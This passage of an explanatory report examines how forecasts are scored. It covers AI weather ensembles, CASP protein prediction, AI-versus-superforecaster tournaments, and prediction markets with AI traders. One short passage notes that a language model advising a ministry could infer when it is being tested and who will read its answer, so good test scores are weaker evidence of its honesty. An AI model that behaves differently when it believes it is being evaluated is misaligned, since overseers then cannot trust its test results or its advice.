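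The CRPS is the total, 0.78°C. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 32°C would score 1°C. That forecast would score better than the ensemble on a day that reached exactly 32°C. But if 30, 32 and 34°C are equally likely, the single-number forecast averages 1.33°C and the ensemble averages 0.89°C, where lower is better. A forecaster therefore scores better on average by stating the right amount of uncertainty.

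### Comparing models on the same days

To compare models fairly, forecast centres score them on the same places, variables, starting times and number of days ahead. For example, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a physics-based one, using forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, up to ten days ahead. Centres usually score forecasts against an "analysis", a centre's best estimate of the weather at each point on a grid, which it calculates from observations and a physics-based model.

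The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what meteorologists widely regard as the leading physics-based forecasting system. In July 2025 it began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside that system. The ensemble consists of 51 slightly different forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). According to the Belgian weather site meteo.be, ECMWF trained it using a version of the CRPS, a training method that *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) introduced.

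Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's AI forecasts typically have errors 5–15% lower than its physics-based ones several days ahead. The AI precipitation forecasts are about 10% better, which amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. The AI forecasts locate tropical cyclones better but predict their intensity less well, because they make storms too weak. ECMWF's technical advisory committee noted that the AI forecasts led on many measures and changed less from one run to the next, but had lost a little skill over the previous year. ECMWF has kept the physics-based system, which its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls indispensable for fine detail. That system has a resolution of 9 km, compared with 31 km for the AI system.

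Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) was the first AI model to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It is a diffusion model, which produces a forecast by gradually removing noise. Its developers did not train it on the CRPS, but they did train its successor, WeatherNext 2, that way. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) settled the new model's design using 2022 data and tested it on 2023 data. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average.

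Training on the CRPS at each location does not guarantee good forecasts for a whole region. A model could give every district the right chance of a dry week and still be badly wrong about the chance that all are dry at once, which matters more to someone buying grain. Alet and colleagues therefore also scored regional averages and maximums, and WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast by 8.7% on averages and 7.5% on maximums. They suggest that the model learned how weather in different places is related because the same 32 random numbers generate the variation everywhere in a forecast.

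Google launched a newer model, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026 and says it is now part of Search and Maps (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). Google reports Brier scores and CRPS for precipitation up to 50% lower than those of physics-based models. The 50% figure is the best case from Google's own tests, though another organisation, Brightband, runs a live comparison. For tropical cyclones, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its researchers worked with the US National Hurricane Center, and the model also predicted storm intensity well, which ECMWF's AI forecasts do poorly.

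### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues give the example of six scientists whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. They were later acquitted. If people check forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster, because nobody checks the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

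They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that was predictable about each outcome and reported it honestly. Another, the "extremist", had the same knowledge but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the honest forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. Similarly, a ministry that reviewed its advisers only after an export ban would favour whoever predicted a ban every season.

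A judge can safely focus on extremes by choosing the thresholds in advance and scoring every day. Suppose the local heat record is 33°C, and the judge adds up the CRPS only over thresholds above that. On a day that reaches 32°C, the ensemble of 30, 32 and 34°C still gets a penalty of 0.11 for the chance it gave to a record. A forecaster who says 36°C every day gets a penalty of 3 on that day and on every other day without a record.

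### Do AI models miss record-breaking weather?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models on weather that broke local records for the month. In 2020 there were 162,751 cases of record heat, counting each grid point and time separately. ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast had smaller errors than the AI models on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. The researchers concluded that the models have difficulty predicting conditions beyond those in their training data.

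However, these AI models give a single number, and developers usually train such models to minimize squared error, which teaches them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 30, 32 and 34°C are equally likely, the best forecast by that measure is 32°C, which will miss every record above 33°C. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran other checks. One check looked at cases where both the physics-based model and an AI model had forecast a record, and the physics-based model did better there too.

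Biegert and colleagues, who include the lead author of that study, later scored 2022 forecasts from a slightly different set of models in several ways. The physics-based model did best when they scored only records that actually occurred, but at longer ranges it did considerably worse than all three AI models under a score that also penalized false alarms.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not happen | Records predicted for each one observed |
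|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The second score also favours some errors over others, because it can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. So a health service that would much rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave might still prefer the physics-based forecast. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, which a forecast centre can often correct.

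AI ensembles avoid much of this problem because they can assign some probability to a record without making it their central forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on heat in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and a version of GenCast's was 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%, so the AI models' lead over a corrected system is smaller.

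The results also depended on which weather record was used to score the forecasts. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat, but agreed on only 317,268. The AI models clearly won when Wessel and colleagues used the reconstruction on which developers had fine-tuned them, but the results were mixed with the other one. When scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was still ahead on record heat, by 10% to 19% depending on the time of day.

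*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which four AI ensembles also beat the physics-based one on record heat and cold. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model did much worse than the physics-based ensemble. There is little evidence about the most extreme heat, because only 28 cases passed the highest threshold and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. In forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on record heat came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is better at predicting the heatwaves that do happen.

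### Predicting structures before anyone has seen them

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can measure the shape by experiment, but this is slow and difficult. Every two years since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well people and programs can predict the shape.

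In the procedure that CASP (2026) describes, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve, and the organisers release the amino acid sequences. Entrants submit predicted structures before the experimental answers are public, which prevents the leakage that can ruin a backtest. Independent assessors, who are not allowed to compete in the part they assess, then compare the predictions with the experiments.

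In 2020, AlphaFold2 and similar methods greatly improved accuracy, and many of their predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experiments. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold2's accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* reports that DeepMind later released more than 200 million predicted structures and that two of its researchers won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

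CASP mainly grades how closely predicted shapes match measured ones, so it doesn't use a proper scoring rule the way weather centres do. But entrants also estimate the accuracy of their own predictions, and CASP has found these estimates consistently reliable for proteins. A biologist who can't follow the calculation therefore has some guidance about which predictions to trust.

Success on single proteins did not carry over to every related problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found no single protein domain in 2024 whose basic fold every method got wrong. In the same round, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rated more than 30% of protein complexes as highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their targets. Each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. AI methods for RNA were usually no better than older ones, and both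 failed badly when no similar structure was known. CASP also lists membrane proteins, viral proteins and the binding of drug-like molecules as weak areas.

The 2026 round focused on these difficult cases, and its results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team's system generates candidate structures with several prediction programs and then selects the best. It beat its rivals in these categories, but it could still have got many of the immune complexes wrong.

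### Why political advice is harder to check

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction come close to meeting all four conditions for outcome checking, much closer than advice about a wheat export ban does.

| Condition | Weather | Protein structure | Advice on an export ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many questions | Thousands of places every day, though neighbouring places share the same weather | More than 150 targets in the 2024 round | A few decisions a season, often with a shared cause |
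| Prompt answers | Within about two weeks | Within months | Weeks for a ban, years for its wider effects |
| Honest records | Many instruments, though reconstructions disagree about extremes | Experiments and independent assessors | Governments and traders may have a stake in the answer |
| No influence on the result | Forecasts do not change the weather | Predictions do not change the molecule | Advice can change prices and policy |

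Tampering with one weather sensor could decide a bet on that sensor's reading, but it would barely affect a score averaged over the whole world. By contrast, a political question often depends on a single announcement or document.

The weather models also had little opportunity to mislead anyone. WeatherNext 2 calculates each step of a forecast from the two previous states of the atmosphere and some random numbers. It receives no information about who will read the forecast or whether it is being tested. A language model that advises a ministry may be able to infer both from the question, so good test scores are weaker evidence that it will be honest when a decision depends on its answer.

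Forecast centres could also compare AI models with a strong physics-based system on the same days. An official facing a political crisis may have no equally good forecast to compare an AI's with, particularly if the crisis has few precedents. The protein results give some reason for caution about such crises, since the methods did worst where they had few similar examples to learn from.

A ministry wants to know what to do as well as what will happen. Weather centres can score a rain forecast whether or not farmers harvest early. But if a ministry follows advice to buy wheat early, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited, so nobody can score the advice against that outcome.

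## Live tournaments between AI systems and human forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast public events a few months ahead about as accurately as top human forecasters. The main evidence comes from live tournaments, in which people and AI systems make forecasts before anyone knows the answers. It is less clear how much information the AI systems add to the market prices they can read. Tournaments also rarely cover the long-range questions a ministry might ask.

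### Why live tests are stronger than backtests

Live tournaments record every forecast before the answer exists, which rules out leakage and stops developers from picking a lucky result. In a backtest, a developer can adjust a system, rerun it on the same questions and report the best of many versions.

Metaculus (2026) reviewed several backtests that seemed to show AI systems beating skilled people. In one, by Phan and colleagues, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system was ahead only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd, and an informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result. In a more careful backtest, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. Its developers also tested it live against market prices, but 64 questions were too few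 to show which was more accurate.

### Where superforecasters came from

The human standard in these contests comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded from 2011 to 2015. University-led teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on several hundred questions about world events, most of which resolved within a year. Forecasters could update their answers daily, and the organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, with or without a short training course in probability.

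After each season, the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters and grouped them into elite teams. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. Some of this stability may have come from the elite teams, because teams forecast better than individuals in the project's experiments. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

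### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, makes the best-known claim that AI has caught up with human forecasters. The institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing tournament with 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half, "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Entrants can see the market's price for these questions from ten days before their forecasts are due.

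Entrants answer different rounds, so raw Brier scores would favour entrants with easier rounds. For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the due date. If the price is 60%, a system forecasts 70%, and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 for the price and 0.09 for the system. The system's adjusted score is therefore −0.07, where lower is better. For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did on the same questions. The overall score weights the two question types equally.

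On the main "tournament" leaderboard, developers may use any aid, including search tools and several models at once. A system appears there 50 days after its first forecasts, when enough questions have resolved to make its rank fairly stable. A preliminary leaderboard, based only on dataset questions, shows results after about ten days, but these can change quickly. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

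### The dispute over parity

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several systems. Under the null hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified AI system had done before.

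A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. A small test can miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that the forecasters compared here are equally accurate. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, so the comparison would be imprecise however many questions the AI systems answered.

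Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the original project and sells superforecasters' services, raised several objections in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also considered many of the market questions too easy to look up, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

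The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the superforecasters and the latest AI systems have no questions in common, so comparing them depends on the difficulty adjustment. In a pseudonymous reanalysis from August in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters beat 2024 market prices by 0.0173 Brier points on average, while Cassi's system beat later prices by 0.0220. Comparing these leads is fair only if prices were about equally hard to beat in both periods. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been given questions on which prices are easier to beat, and found that this barely mattered. However, that check can't show whether the markets have become more accurate since 2024.

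The comparison also gave the humans an advantage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it set single AI models against the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median usually beats most of its members. The advantage is smaller against a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged most of the statistical problems itself. It said the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, further resolutions could change the ranking, and the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026, but had published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment argued beforehand that a round in the same format would only update the baseline and would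 not show what superforecasters can do in teams.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

A series of tournaments on Metaculus avoids many of these problems because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten "Pro" forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that were also given to AI forecasting programs, or bots. Metaculus compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of a team of ten bots. It chose the bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

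The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), where each probability is the one the team gave to the actual outcome. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. An average of −20 means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did (for example, 61% against 50%), and an average of −1.25 means about 1% more.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
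|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score, and the interval beside it follows from the two-sided p-value of 0.935. The spring average is further from zero, but the spring result is more informative because its interval is narrower. That interval makes it unlikely that the Pros' true advantage was more than about 5% in the probability they gave to the outcome. The summer interval is consistent with a somewhat larger lead for either side.

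These results answer some of Good Judgment's objections. The Pros were forecasting in 2026, had three days for each question, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. In July, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier seasons as evidence that people were still well ahead, but both 2026 comparisons were close to a tie.

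Individual people did better than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots helped, but adding too many lowered the score. The team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros in summer, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An official who wants to average several AI forecasts should therefore first check which systems have good records.

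Some of the bots' points came from the format of the questions rather than from knowledge about the world. Some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, used a format meant for continuous quantities. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving their forecasts of deliveries. Human forecasters could not easily do the same because they entered their forecasts by clicking on a graph. When Metaculus found the problem, it converted these questions to a format with whole-number answers.

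### How the rules affect the rankings

Most Metaculus rankings use peer scores. A forecaster's peer score on a question is its log score minus the average log score of the other forecasters, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to an export ban, and the ban happens. Their peer scores are about 49, 6 and −55. The scores always add up to zero, as in Hudson's method for competing predictors.

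Peer scores depend on who else takes part, so a score of 15 is a smaller achievement against casual visitors to the site than against professionals. Peer scores also depend on timing, because the ordinary version averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open. Suppose two forecasters say 50% on a 100-day question until decisive news arrives, and then both move to 95%, one immediately and the other ten days later. If the event happens, the faster one finishes about six points ahead, although neither anticipated the news. This averaging helps bots, which can check the news at any hour. For the contest between bots and Pros, Metaculus uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecasts that stand when a question closes.

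Tournaments usually rank forecasters by total score, so answering more questions also helps. In the combined spring ranking of bots and Pros, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points over 71 questions and came 15th, while a Pro who averaged 18.6 over all 99 questions came 12th. Ranking by total stops someone from winning with a few lucky answers, but it also lowers the rank of good forecasters who have less time.

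The effect is larger in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the lower half of that group.

An AI system won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. In the previous Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten.

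The Cup is good evidence that AI systems can compete with keen human forecasters, but poor evidence about which forecaster is best, because it has only about fifty questions and its entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournament results as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that has done well in the Cup, so this caution goes against the author's commercial interest.

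### Knowledge or a copied price?

An AI system can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the price it was shown. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model may have copied them, but a well-informed forecaster who thought the prices were about right would also stay close to them. A system should therefore be judged on whether its forecasts are more accurate than the prices when the two differ.

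Dominus tested this by reanalyzing 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. ForecastBench reports scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and forecasting 50% every time scores 50. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price as the forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
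| ForecastBench's own model runs without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price from the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the scores of ForecastBench's own models by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The due-date price was ten days newer than the one entrants saw, so it was harder to beat. Even so, about three-quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than a copy of the price entrants saw would have.

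Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the reanalysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, the only such group in the tournament, but less so for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard, a position it could have reached partly by luck. Cassi's system led the superforecasters by only 0.005 Brier points, much less than the uncertainty in either score.

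The system uses the market price. When an earlier version's forecast was far from that price, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters also saw the prices and mentioned them in some of their written explanations, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

Two other analyses support the view that most AI systems add little to a market price. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026) tested a search-based system called BLF and three leading competitors on 400 resolved ForecastBench questions. The baseline used no AI, only the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. BLF was the only system to beat it significantly overall. BLF gained 4.5 index points on dataset questions and 2.3 on market questions,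 but the market gain could easily be chance. The backtest had 200 market questions, so it could have missed a modest real improvement. The preprint *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covered 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that leading language models contributed almost nothing beyond the price and that larger models were no better. Superforecasters contributed much more in the one round for which their forecasts were available.

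Market prices are hard to improve on partly because many of the questions are nearly settled. In half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%. An official with access to an active market should therefore judge a system by how much it improves on the market price. For a question with no market, such as one about a little-known export regulation, a high ForecastBench score on market questions may overstate what the system can do alone. The 51.5 in the table probably understates what the best systems can do, because they search for evidence themselves, while ForecastBench gives the models behind that score no news. The Metaculus contest is a better guide because the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, although they may have found prices for similar questions elsewhere.

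### Which forecasts the results cover

The official's question about an export ban before 31 March is similar to those in the tournaments. It is about a public event, news reports contain relevant evidence, and the answer will be known within months. For such a question, the official can reasonably treat a forecast from a top-ranked AI system much like one from a skilled human forecaster, even without being able to follow the system's analysis.

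The evidence covers shorter periods than the original superforecasting tournament did. The Cup lasts four months, and the spring questions for bots and Pros resolved between January and May. When a system first appears on the main ForecastBench leaderboard, its score can include only questions that resolved within about 50 days. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people are still better at forecasting several years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

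Skill may also vary by type of question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there thought in autumn 2026 that AI systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Skill on conditional questions matters to a ministry that asks what will happen to bread prices if it buys early.

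Human and AI forecasters also predict AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, the top forecasters in both groups gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Astral Codex Ten describes several years of similar underestimates, although these may share a cause.

A tournament record also applies only to a particular system at a particular time. Metaculus lets developers change their bots during a season, and a company may sell the official a different version from the one that was scored. The official can reduce this problem by testing the current version on export decisions in many countries. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, the ministry could buy a hundred forecasts of export decisions for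 less than one from a human team.

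## Prediction markets as a reward for better information

If several AI systems give the ministry different forecasts, the official still has to decide how much weight each one deserves. In a prediction market, the forecasters do that job by trading, and the official only has to read the price. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who believes an export ban is 80% likely expects to profit by buying at any price below 80 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so traders make money by moving the price towards the truth.

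*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites some early successes of prediction markets. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat its official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets were more accurate than major US election polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. But an ordinary market needs at least two people who want to bet on the same event. A poorly informed person has little reason to bet against someone who may know more, so a question about one country's export gazette might attract no traders.

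### Paying the log score in steps

Hanson's solution, which also appears in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), is the logarithmic market scoring rule. A sponsor, such as the ministry, posts an opening probability, and anyone may change it at any time. When the question resolves, each trader receives the log score of their own report minus the log score of the report they replaced, multiplied by a constant b. A trader who moves the price from p to q therefore receives

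b·ln(q/p) if the event happens

b·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not

A negative amount is a loss. The trader cannot change the earlier report, so subtracting its score does not change which new report is best. Since the log score is strictly proper, the best report is what the trader believes. The table shows three traders in a market with b = 100 and amounts in dollars.

| Change in price | If there is a ban | If there is no ban | Average gain expected by a trader who believes the new price |
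|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | +47.0 | −91.6 | +19.3 |
| 80% to 60% | −28.8 | +69.3 | +10.5 |
| 60% to 90% | +40.5 | −138.6 | +22.6 |
| All three together | +58.8 | −160.9 | |

The intermediate reports cancel out, so the total depends only on the opening and final prices. If the market opens at 50%, the ministry can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, however many people trade. If it opens at 10%, the ministry could lose $230 when a ban happens. But if 10% is its honest estimate, its expected loss is at most $32.5, which is b times the entropy of that estimate (a standard measure of uncertainty).

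The rule also works as an automatic dealer that always offers to buy or sell. To move the price from 50% to 80%, the first trader pays $91.6 for 138.6 contracts. The first contract costs about 50 cents and the last about 80 cents. If there is a ban, the contracts pay $138.6, for a profit of $47.0. When only one person trades, the rule is the same as an ordinary scoring rule, and adding more traders makes it a market.

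The constant b determines how much the ministry pays for information. With b = 100, the expected reward for evidence that would move an honest forecast from 50% to either 80% or 20% is about $19. If the evidence costs $100 to collect, b must be about 520 for the expected reward to cover that cost, which raises the ministry's largest possible loss to about $360. The blog post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests setting b higher for more important questions. It also points out that the sponsor pays for information that everyone else can read for free.

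Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic version is the only market scoring rule that lets people bet on a conditional probability without changing the probability of the condition. For example, a bet that bread prices will rise if there is a ban changes the probability of a rise given a ban, but not the probability of a ban. For a given b, the maximum expected cost of forecasting every combination of a set of events is also no higher than that of forecasting each event separately, although calculating the prices can become very slow.

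The honesty result has limits. A trader with only $50 can move the price from 50% to about 70%, and the official can't tell whether that trader believed 70% or ran out of money. A trader who dislikes risk may also stop before the price reaches their own estimate. Someone who expects to trade again may hide their evidence, or even push the price the wrong way, hoping to profit from other people's mistakes later.

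### What trading profits show

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, traders mostly bet against one another, so their profits come from other traders rather than a sponsor. AI companies now advertise their trading results. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. The newspaper also reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The Hürriyet Daily News identifies him as Preseen's cofounder Theo Summer and reports that he used AI tools.

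These results are less informative than they look, because people heard about them only after they turned out well. Someone with no skill who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, but if a million such people tried, about 18 could succeed. Few people bet that recklessly for months, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the return, but its size doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. A 6% gain is much weaker evidence of skill, because anyone can have a 94% chance of making it by buying a fairly priced contract at 94 cents.

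In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing their traders in advance. They gave six leading language models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, with a decision every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for the last month and could search for markets themselves. Models that did more research did no better. The six traded in the same 29 series of Kalshi markets, so their losses are not six independent results. The models are also almost a year old, and they had none of the extra systems that forecasting companies build.

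Profit depends on how a forecaster bets as well as on the quality of the forecasts, so a good forecaster can lose money and a poor one can make it. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates what different betting rules would have earned from one AI system's archived forecasts on Polymarket. Staking $10 on every bet that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Staking more where the system disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%, because the largest disagreements were often the system's mistakes. The researchers' preferred rule, which dropped doubtful bets and limited the size of the rest, gained 15.9%.

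Yet the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 on resolved bets, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Even on the bets that the profitable rule kept, the forecasts scored 0.258. The test covered only 58 bets, some still unresolved, so the exact returns mean little. An official who wants to know how well a system forecasts should score its probabilities directly and treat its trading profits as a supplement.

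### Whether AI traders learn from one another

A market is most useful when each trader knows something different and the price combines what they know. This requires traders to work out what others know from how they trade. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can do this. Three AI traders took turns trading in a market that used Hanson's rule. Each had private information about three yes/no signals, and their combined information was enough to determine the answer with certainty.

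In the easiest version, each trader saw one signal, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of the three signals were positive. If the first trader sees a positive signal, the chance of "yes" is 75%, so an honest trader moves the price to 75%. The second trader can infer the first signal from that price. If its own signal is also positive, it can move the price to 100%.

The hardest version was based on a well-known logic puzzle. Each of the three traders saw two of the three signals, with a different signal hidden from each trader. The answer was "yes" only if exactly two signals were positive. All three were positive, so the answer was "no". The first two traders each saw two positive signals and should have left the price at 50%. If the signal hidden from the third trader had been negative, the second trader could have deduced the answer and moved the price to 100%. The third trader should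 therefore have inferred from the unchanged price that the answer was "no".

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026, mostly with small or older models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within ten points of the right answer.

| Difficulty | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier models, April |
|---|---|---|
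| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models mainly became more cautious on the hardest problem. These markets ended within ten points of the wrong answer 30.3% of the time across all the January teams, compared with 10.4% in April. The share that ended near 50% rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Ending near 50% is a safer failure, but an official who sees that price could wrongly conclude that nobody has useful evidence. Models released since April may do better.

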